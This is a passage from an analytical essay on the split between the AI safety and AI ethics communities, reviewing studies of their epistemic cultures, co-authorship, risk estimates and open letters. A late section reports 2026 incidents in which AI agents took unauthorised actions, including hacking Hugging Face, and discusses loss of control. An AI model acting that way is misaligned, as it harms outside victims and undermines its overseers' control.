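In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety field passes on its ideas. They describe the field as an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They looked at four activities through which the field spreads its ideas, as listed by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed worked: online community-building (through web forums and career advising), AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

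Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who wants to do good. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of humanity. She then takes a job building language models and, in her spare time, reads the safety papers that people post on the same forums. She could do this without reading a paper from an AI ethics conference.

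Each of these activities also teaches a way of thinking. Forecasters get used to putting numbers on events that have never happened, and prize competitions direct people towards questions that the sponsors have chosen. Someone with this background may find it evasive to refuse to estimate the probability of an AI takeover, whereas the AI ethicists whose complaints Bristow and colleagues collected think it is a mistake to attach a probability to an unprecedented catastrophe. Both sides can be sincere, and arguing about how high the probability is will not settle which is right.

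Money helped the community grow. Ahmed and colleagues point to the grants Sam Bankman-Fried's fund made in 2022, and note that the community continued to thrive after the fund collapsed. Donors paid for some of the separate training, so it is not fully independent of the funding that Gebru criticises.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. One such strength could be review by outsiders, who do not share a field's assumptions and may ask researchers to defend them. AI ethics could have the same weakness, but Ahmed and colleagues chose to study only the safety community, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that equivalent research on AI ethics is largely lacking, so nobody can yet say which field is more closed to outsiders.

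### What researchers accept as evidence

If training shapes standards of evidence, researchers from different disciplines should disagree about which methods are useful. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Of the 93, 32 worked mainly on technical research, 26 on sociotechnical research (which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 on governance and 10 on normative research. The respondents rated how useful different methods would be for studying several risks, including biased decisions, the erosion of human skills and human extinction. Some methods involved human participants, such as testing a safeguard with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark.

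For serious existing risks, sociotechnical researchers rated the human methods 0.74 points higher than the alternatives. Technical researchers also preferred them, but by 0.32 points less. The preference was 0.33 points smaller for future risks. These estimates imply that for a serious future risk, a sociotechnical researcher would still favour human methods by about 0.4 points, while a technical researcher would rate them almost the same as the alternatives. Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less often than the others.

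The interviews suggest some reasons. One technical researcher thought that qualitative evidence was perhaps "easier to manipulate" than quantitative evidence. A sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues are so obsessed with scale that they dismiss a study of ten people, even though asking ten people careful questions can reveal a lot. The criticism did not always follow disciplinary lines. Another technical researcher called the field's habit of scoring systems from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary", and a governance researcher thought many experiments on AI users were badly designed.

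Supervisors pass these preferences on. One doctoral student described an adviser who only wanted to beat benchmarks and achieve AGI. The student planned to work on other questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with human participants because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Cost also matters. One interviewee put a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000. These pressures can exist without anyone attacking the other field, though the woman's experience suggests that prejudice can contribute to them.

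However, researchers from different disciplines did not differ significantly in how serious they considered the risks. Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate each risk by its likelihood and severity combined, and participants rated human extinction as one of the higher risks, along with biased decisions. Governance researchers differed only in thinking the risks were closer in time. This is evidence against the idea that different training leads people to different judgments about extinction.

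The sample weakens that evidence. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists to bring the two fields together. Someone who considers talk of extinction absurd has little reason to attend. Of the 93 participants, 77 said they worked in more than one area, so they may be unusually open to other disciplines. The groups were also small enough that moderate differences could have gone undetected, and "sociotechnical" is not another name for AI ethics.

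### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the separation on a larger scale by mapping who had written papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They classified each author in the same way, using the combined matches from all of that author's papers.

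In the resulting network, each point is an author who wrote at least two of the papers, and a line joins any two authors who have written together. Homophily is the share of lines that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 83.1% for the whole network. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers.

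The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a tie between the fields counts once in the overall figure but lowers the figures for both safety and ethics. In a network with 100 ties, the three percentages imply roughly 47 between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between the fields. If these people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, about half the ties would still have joined members of the same field. The separation is real, but the 83.1% should be compared with about 50% rather than with zero.

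Those three kinds of tie also account for all the ties, so mixed authors were not counted as a separate group. Yet they made up 51% of the network, or 2,328 of 4,564 people. Roytburg and Miller must either have left them out or assigned each one to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1% excludes the people most likely to work across the divide. If they assigned them to a side, many of the ties "within" a field involve people who have published on both subjects. Either way, the figure does not mean that four out of five collaborations are between people who work exclusively in one field.

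The number of mixed authors also depends on the choice of keywords. Roytburg and Miller counted "interpretability", "explainability", "testing" and "validation" as safety words, and "transparency" and "copyright" as ethics words. A researcher who tests a method for reducing bias could count as a mixed author just by mentioning validation, without having thought about loss of control. The safety label also covers people who study jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules) or how models handle unfamiliar data, many of whom may never have written about an AI takeover. The network therefore shows which topics people publish on, and is only indirect evidence of which camp they feel they belong to.

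Specialisation alone could produce high homophily. Heart surgeons mostly write with other heart surgeons because they share patients and techniques, which does not imply hostility towards other doctors. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomly altered versions of itself, which shows that the grouping is not due to chance. But they did not compare it with other pairs of specialisms, such as translation and computer vision, so we cannot say whether safety and ethics researchers avoid each other more than researchers on different topics normally do.

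In Roytburg and Miller's network, the best-connected 5% of authors, or about 228 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety authors to ethics authors. The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of these connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results count authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends so heavily on a few individuals.

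Their own control undermines this conclusion. When they kept the network unchanged but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the same share of authors carried 86.4% of the connections. Most co-authorship networks have a few prolific people at the centre, and chains between almost any two groups pass through them. The difference between 88.1% and 86.4% is statistically significant but too small to reveal much about safety and ethics in particular.

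The gap also looks smaller when measured by distance in the network. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But according to the appendix to *Mind the Gap!*, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. A randomly chosen ethics researcher is thus slightly more likely to be connected within five steps to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across the fields is no longer statistically significant. Safety researchers form a fairly compact group while ethics researchers are scattered, which doesn't fit well with a picture of two closed camps.

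Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints and forum posts. Including them might make the fields look further apart, since the forums have few regular contributors from AI ethics. It could also reveal collaborations that were never presented at a conference.

### How often authors confront the other field

Researchers can read and criticise each other without writing together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, a philosopher with her own theory of existential risk, examined what authors say about the other field. They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how substantively it discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, which is how far it combines ideas from both fields. They counted scores of 1 and 2 as low and the rest as high, so each paper falls into one of four modes.

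| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

In coexistence, an author puts the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict. In critical bridging, an author addresses the disagreements and looks for work that would serve both fields. Of the 3,536 papers whose full text was available, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 72 as coexistence, 59 as critical bridging, 32 as confrontation and the remaining 95.4% as disengaged.

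Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone writing about biased loan decisions has no particular reason to mention loss of control, and their paper would receive low scores for leaving it out. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Separate training could explain this, but so could an ordinary division of labour.

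The name "radical confrontation" is also stronger than the scoring justifies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the term as an effort to discredit the other side, but a calm argument that the other field is mistaken can earn the same pair of scores. One of their examples is the argument that concern about loss of control is premature, which a critic can make without hostility. The 32 papers may therefore include some that are merely critical.

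The ethics side accounts for 26 of the 32. Among papers that refer to the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers are confrontational, compared with 0.9% of safety papers. This matches Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to withdraw come mostly from AI ethics. However, the difference may partly reflect what each field publishes. Ethics conferences accept essays that criticise a research programme, whereas a safety researcher with a low opinion of AI ethics would struggle to fit that opinion into a paper on training methods and might post it online instead.

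Only 14 of the 32 confrontational papers touch on catastrophe and how to frame it. About a third discuss moral reasoning, and a slightly larger share discuss how systems learn what people want. Both shares are roughly three or more times as high as among disengaged papers. Much of the published conflict is therefore about whose values an AI system should follow, which a researcher can argue about without taking a position on whether AI might escape control.

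All these counts depend on the judgement of GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used to score the papers. They then scored 272 of the papers themselves: all 172 that the model had initially placed in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

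Where the people checking the model disagreed with it, they read its reasons and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of this improvement may be genuine, because a reader can overlook a passage in a long paper. But the higher figures don't measure independent agreement, because the model's explanations had influenced the checkers.

The sample of 100 disengaged papers is also too small to detect something rare reliably. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, it could have been wrong about as many as 3% of all the disengaged papers. That would be about 100 misclassified papers, three times the 32 it found to be confrontational. If all of them were confrontational, confrontation would still be rare, at around 4% of the total, but the exact figure of 32 deserves little weight.

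Authors who engage with the other field seldom reject its concerns outright. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, identified 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. It classified 71% as endorsements, 26% as qualified acceptance, and only 17 positions (1.4%) as contesting a risk or remedy. Nobody checked these classifications independently, and some of the endorsements concern risks from the author's own field. Even so, the result suggests that authors who write about both fields usually argue over conditions and emphasis.

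Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their data exclude private funding, lobbying and the sociology of the two communities, which they say "may be the primary drivers of radical confrontation". They also left out work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to combine the fields, so they probably undercounted bridging. Their research can show that authors rarely attack the other field in these papers, but not why some do.

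Much of the public quarrel also takes place on social media, on Bender and Hanna's podcast and in talks like those Häggström describes, which neither study covered. The ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection come only from two conferences, so they don't include Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper, which appeared in the journal *First Monday*. Reviewers may also remove insults before publication, so a researcher who is polite in print may be contemptuous online.

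Researchers in the two fields rarely confront each other in print, which is still evidence against the view that the fields are in constant conflict. Most publish on their own subjects and don't discuss the other field, so the public quarrel may involve a small and unusually visible minority. The majority's silence is hard to interpret, because a fairness researcher who never mentions loss of control may think the idea absurd or may worry about it in private, and her papers would look the same either way.

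## What the claims themselves say

Loss of control would be unprecedented, would require AI to become far more capable than most critics think it is, and would involve harm caused by the AI itself. If critics reject this risk because of these features, and not because of its connection with effective altruism, they should be just as hard on claims from their own side that have the same features.

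### Systems that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that scholars and policymakers worry about what AI will do when it works and pay too little attention to whether it works at all. MIDAS, an algorithm used in Michigan, wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One man accused of fraud had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. From a database of over 800 incidents, Raji and colleagues identified 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology's failure caused the harm. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as reading a person's character from their face. Others had design faults, broke down in real use or lacked the abilities their sellers claimed.

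Raji and colleagues called loss of control an extremely premature concern. They pointed out that researchers who fear people will give AI the wrong goal assume the industry can get AI to carry out any goal at all.

Raji and colleagues made much the same complaint about AI ethics. Fairness researchers often look for the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which assumes that the model was accurate to begin with. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough candidates from protected groups, but rarely whether it can identify good employees. Raji and colleagues also criticised people who expect language models to flood the world with convincing misinformation. They presented the paper at FAccT, so they were telling their own community that much of its research made the same mistake, which is hard to explain as loyalty to a camp.

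One of their examples fits Bender's point that surveillance can do harm whether or not the technology works. New York's transport authority went ahead with its facial recognition programme after a test with a reported error rate of 100%.

Raji and colleagues chose the 283 cases because the technology had failed, so the cases can't show how often AI fails, and the newest are from 2021, before ChatGPT. The argument also treats "works too well" and "does not work" as opposites, but a system can be good at reaching goals and bad at keeping to the ones its operators intended, and such a system can be more dangerous than one that doesn't work at all. Raji and colleagues cite the industry's failure to make AI do what it is told as a reason not to worry yet about losing control, while safety researchers regard that same failure as the problem.

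### Probabilities without precedents

Arvind Narayanan, Lazar and Howard's co-author on the extinction essay, has also criticised the probabilities people attach to the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor describe how forecasters usually justify a probability. Car insurers count past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers use physics and records of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one will strike. Neither method works for extinction by AI, because nothing similar has happened and nobody has a reliable theory of how the technology and its governance will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement.

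Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

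A good track record doesn't show whose estimates to trust on very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

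These objections would apply to anyone's estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss who makes the estimates. They say that forecasters overlap heavily with effective altruists, and that within the safety community a high estimate of doom seems to have become a way to signal commitment. They add that this doesn't make any individual forecaster biased, and they use it mainly to explain why averaging many forecasts may not remove the error. Their case against the numbers would be nearly as strong without these remarks.

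But an unreliable estimate isn't necessarily too high. Someone who has no idea whether the chance of extinction is 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and gives each figure equal weight, gets an average of about 2.8%, almost all of it from the highest figure. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify ignoring the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the equal weights are as arbitrary as any other guess. One of their readers objected that if nobody knows the odds, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

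Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the political principle that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Critics who want to ban facial recognition also bear that burden, but they can point to people the police have wrongly arrested. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus defended probabilities because they let others check who makes accurate predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for near-term AI milestones, where results arrive soon enough to compare.

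Their argument supports the claim that nobody knows how likely loss of control is. Calling loss of control science fiction implies that its probability is close to zero, and that claim needs a further argument, such as the one about capability.

### Machines or companies

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's (2026) review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI is the most detailed attempt to identify the assumptions behind claims about that risk. Many of the papers compare AI with humans and treat the two as rivals. A considerable number define dangerous AI by consciousness, self-awareness or other inner states, and some assume that AI will eventually have them. One says that AI will acquire motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Others calculate probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think make guesses look precise.

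The clearest pattern they found was that hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, data centres, investment or politics on which AI development depends. The papers presented AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply kept growing. A reader who studies how companies build and sell technology would find this implausible whoever wrote it, because companies can run out of money and governments can cut off the supply of chips.

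Bareis and colleagues' search method probably strengthened the pattern. They looked for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and kept only papers whose main subject was existential risk. An engineer who tests whether a model obeys a shutdown command doesn't need to mention extinction, so the search would tend to miss the most concrete research on control. Loss of control also doesn't require consciousness, so refuting the papers that assume consciousness leaves other arguments for the risk intact.

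One of the exceptions Bareis and colleagues discuss suggests how much it matters who does the harm. A paper by Leggett compares uncontrollable AI to capitalism and argues that people have already built a "corporate market machine" that manipulates individuals and is "infinitely better, already, at this task than any human is". Bareis and colleagues present this as a novel perspective, though it is as bold as many of the claims they call unsubstantiated. They seem readier to accept a story about losing control when the thing out of control is an economic system. That supports the content explanation, but it also suggests that sympathy for a claim's politics can lower the standard of evidence.

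Bareis and colleagues don't fully separate the content of a claim from its source. Their closing checklist for judging claims about existential risk includes whether the people making them, or their organisations, have an interest in drawing attention to AI. They also say that Peter Thiel's and Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped put existential risk at the centre of American policy. Andreessen has called the people who warn of that risk a doomsday cult. Grouping him with them makes sense if they all belong to one Silicon Valley elite, but not on the basis of their claims.

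The simplest content explanation is the root difference that Bristow and colleagues describe. They write that the safety side thinks people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while the ethics side considers this extremely unlikely, if not impossible, for the foreseeable future. Disputes about urgency, regulation and funding could all follow from this difference.

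Bristow and colleagues present this as an interpretation of the two stereotypes and did not measure what individuals believe. They also describe a difference in values that doesn't depend on how likely a risk is. The safety side mostly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics side prioritizes people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Evidence that AI was becoming harder to control might therefore change an ethics researcher's estimate of the risk without changing what she works on.

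### The distraction objection

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* singled out that line for criticism the following year. In September 2026 an essay in the British magazine *Prospect* quoted a similar complaint by Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London. He thinks people who build regulation around a "future fantasy" lose sight of where power lies.

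The objection is about priority. It assumes that attention is limited and that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms instead of increasing the total. Neither assumption implies that extinction is unlikely. If the risk were large, the safety side could complain that talk of present harms takes attention from extinction, and some of its members do compare work on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

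Critics often combine the objection with a separate judgement about probability. In *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, Helfrich, who manages a programme on technology and ethics at the University of Edinburgh, says that AI as generally capable as a person is a long way off and that existential risk is "largely a bugbear and a distraction". The first claim is a reason for the second. If she came to think such AI was close, she would need another defence of her priorities, perhaps one based on the values that Bristow and colleagues describe.

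Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and the United Kingdom. Treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in tone from affecting the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, or how great its impact would be.

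The table gives the estimated effects of the headlines about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values for multiple testing because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
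| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. The only sign of distraction was a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just missed the usual threshold for significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. Judging by the unadjusted p-value in the third study (0.45), the true effect probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. People in every group rated immediate harms as more likely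 than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that alarming headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't test Stilgoe's complaint, which is about regulators. Survey participants can rate every risk highly, but policymakers have limited time and must choose which risks to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on the risks of treating chatbots as human, accepts the finding but leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects political agendas, funding and whose expertise counts.

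The warnings seem to have reached politicians. Bareis and colleagues note that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. To show that this was a distraction, someone would have to find a measure against present harms that officials dropped or delayed because of it. Grunewald's indicators suggest that interest in AI ethics grew in the months after the two open letters of 2023, but they can't establish whether the warnings held back legislation. A critic can therefore know about Hoes and Gilardi's results and still make the objection about institutions without ignoring evidence.

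### Two letters from one institute

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter about autonomous weapons in 2015 and the pause letter in 2023. If critics reject claims because of the organisation behind them, they should have objected to both letters.

| | 2015 letter | 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Cheap weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds and loss of control of civilisation |
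| Who does the harm | Armies, terrorists, dictators and warlords | People in some cases, AI systems in others |
| Request | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Well-known signatories | Elon Musk, Max Tegmark, Stephen Hawking, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Noam Chomsky | Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio |

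The 2015 letter also made a forecast. Its signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years, and thought a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with developing them. They gave no probabilities or data, but they did cite precedents, such as the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Readers could also imagine a dictator using armed drones without believing in a machine with goals of its own.

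Campaigners welcomed the letter. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants such weapons banned, posted a copy that gives a total of 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 researchers in AI and robotics (Stop Killer Robots, 2015). The left-wing website Portside reprinted it as *Autonomous Weapons*, which lists the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division among the signatories. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who had long campaigned for a ban, cited the letter in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

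It was publicly known that people worried about existential risk supported the autonomous weapons letter. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced in *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) that two of its founders and three of its advisers had signed. Musk had pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute that January, six months before the letter. His foundation was still the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, when it gave about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk's funding therefore doesn't explain why the two letters were received so differently.

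The best-known reply to the 2023 letter came three days later, from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major. The institute had cited their paper on the harms of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", in support of the pause. In the reply, published by Gebru's institute DAIR (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated media, but objected that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds. They said the letter had not dealt with exploited workers, stolen data or the concentration of power. They also argued that talking about AI as if it had a mind shifts responsibility from the builders to the product.

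All of these objections concern content, and Bender distinguished between claims within the letter. She was glad that the signatories had asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda, but called the questions that followed "unhinged". The first of those was whether to automate all jobs, which doesn't involve extinction but does assume very capable AI. The organisation and its donors were the same for every question, so they can't explain why her verdicts differed. The level of AI capability that each question assumes fits her verdicts well.

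But she and her co-authors also objected to the letter's source. They called longtermism "a dangerous ideology" and said they were not surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying the letter's priorities benefit the institute's supporters.

Distrust of the source may also have affected how the four read one footnote in the letter. In it, the Future of Life Institute listed eugenics and human cloning as technologies that society had paused and that had "potentially catastrophic" effects. The four replied that eugenics was a real harm and that the letter treated it as "only" potentially catastrophic. Their complaint is fair if it concerns the word "potentially". But the institute was citing eugenics as something people were right to stop, and a friendlier reader would probably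 have noticed that first. Asch's students reacted to the word "politicians" in a similar way.

This would be a better test if the same critics had signed the first letter. LeCun did sign it, but he later called fears of AI taking over preposterous, and his name on the 2023 letter turned out to be fake. He accepted one warning and dismissed the other although the same institute had published both, as the content explanation predicts. But he built AI for Meta and does not belong to the ethics camp, so he is weak evidence about its loyalties. Portside and Stop Killer Robots list none of the reply's four authors among the leading signatories, but they name only a few dozen of the thousands who signed.

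Any of several other changes between 2015 and 2023 could have made the four critics more hostile to the second letter than to the first. The 2015 letter had allies in an existing humanitarian campaign, and Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, rather than the institute, announced it at an AI conference. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, said the institute had "helped organize" it. FAccT did not exist yet, so there was hardly an AI ethics camp to be loyal to. By 2023 Gebru had lost her job at Google over the Stochastic Parrots paper, FTX had collapsed, and ChatGPT had made AI front-page news. The institute had also cited the four critics' research in support of the second letter, which they opposed.

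The institute's more recent statements would allow a fairer comparison. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March 2026, warns against concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, a long-standing concern of AI ethics. If critics of the 2023 letter supported the declaration, content would explain their behaviour well, but association would be the better explanation if they agreed with every line and refused to sign because of who had written it.

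### When the warning comes from Hinton

The opposite comparison keeps the risk the same and changes the person who warns about it. Hinton suits this comparison because he made his reputation in AI research and owes little of it to effective altruism. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. That May he signed the statement on extinction, along with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and more than 350 others, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, and on 9 September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

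The Prospect essay treats Hinton with more respect than Hubinger or Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that week. It calls Coxon a junior researcher and suggests that he and Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers", then says that nobody could describe Hinton that way. It still reaches the same verdict on all three, and its main reply is that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men who create machines too powerful for anyone else to understand.

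Bareis and colleagues respond to Hinton similarly. They observe that celebrated computer scientists such as Hinton and Bengio make some of the strongest claims about AI's dangers or benefits, and ask whether hype is affecting scientific authority. It could be, but their response also resembles the pattern Kahan and colleagues found, in which people doubt experts because of their conclusions.

Critics reject the warning from Hinton much as they reject it from effective altruists, though they object to the source for different reasons. When the Future of Life Institute issued the warning, the Stochastic Parrots authors blamed longtermism. With Hinton, the Prospect writer blames the industry. This suggests that the verdict depends not on the movement's involvement but probably on something else, such as disbelief in very capable AI.

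A defender of the association explanation could answer that critics distrust the whole AI industry, of which effective altruism is only one part. That is possible, but most people who know how to build advanced AI have worked in the industry, so it's unclear whose warning these critics would trust. Hinton left a job at Google and now warns against technology that his own research made possible, so he has less reason than most to exaggerate its dangers. Critics who distrust him as much as the people selling AI need to support their objection with an argument about the technology.

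The Prospect writer does make one such argument. Hinton suspects that today's AI is conscious, and very few cognitive scientists agree. This is a reason to doubt his judgement about minds, but he could still be right about control. To answer his strongest claim, critics would have to explain why people could reliably stop a system that was better than them at planning and persuasion.

### The break-ins of 2026

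In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, including hacking Hugging Face. These incidents tested whether critics respond to new evidence. Critics could have raised their estimate of the risk, interpreted the events to fit their existing views, or questioned the people reporting them.

The critics quoted in Prospect that September mostly questioned the people making the claims. Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which journalists listen credulously to industry insiders and put critics in a "sceptics box". The writer regretted that so few journalists had examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Their claims about the coming decade rest largely on their own judgement, so it is fair to ask about the source. The source is less relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had a victim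 outside OpenAI, so the account of it doesn't depend only on the word of people inside the AI companies.

The essay also accepts that AI could disrupt essential internet services "in the hands of malign actors", a serious danger that the writer doesn't call science fiction. It differs from loss of control in who starts the attack, which again suggests that critics find a risk more credible when a person is behind it.

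Another possible interpretation is corporate negligence, in which a company built a dangerous product, tested it with inadequate safeguards and harmed somebody else. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", had argued in 2023 that responsibility lies with the builders, and Raji and colleagues had included missing safety features in their 2022 list of engineering failures. Critics who blame negligence are therefore applying a view that was already established, so it would be hard to accuse them of inventing it to avoid an embarrassing fact.

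But an event can involve both negligence and loss of control. If a dam bursts because its owner neglected it, the owner is to blame and the water is still out of control. Calling the break-in negligent assigns responsibility for it but leaves open whether companies could stop a more capable system that did the same.

The break-ins also weaken the argument that the risk has no precedent, since something like the early steps of the scenario has now happened. Narayanan and Kapoor accept risk estimates for giant asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Researchers could similarly count the cases in which AI agents exceed their authority in minor ways, and might extrapolate from those. The comparison is limited because AI agents, unlike asteroids, become more capable from one year to the next, and nobody knows whether small incidents predict large ones.

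How far critics should have changed their minds depends on where they started. Suppose a critic gave loss of control a 1% chance, and suppose break-ins like these were three times as likely in a world heading for it as in one that was not. Her estimate should rise to about 3%. She would still call the risk improbable and might say nothing in public, so an observer could not distinguish her from a critic who had ignored the evidence. Telling them apart would require knowing what evidence each had said beforehand would change her mind. A critic who now says that hacking a company is not enough could make her position testable by saying what would be enough.

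## Surveys of researchers' beliefs about risk

Critics rarely say in public how likely they think loss of control is, but thousands of AI researchers have answered survey questions about AI's dangers. If researchers reject the risk because of its association with effective altruism, their answers should vary with their camp or their opinion of the movement, even among those who agree about what AI can do. None of the surveys below breaks down its results by camp or by attitude to effective altruism, but they can still show whether researchers in neither camp also fear surveillance more than an AI takeover.

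### The one thing that worries researchers most

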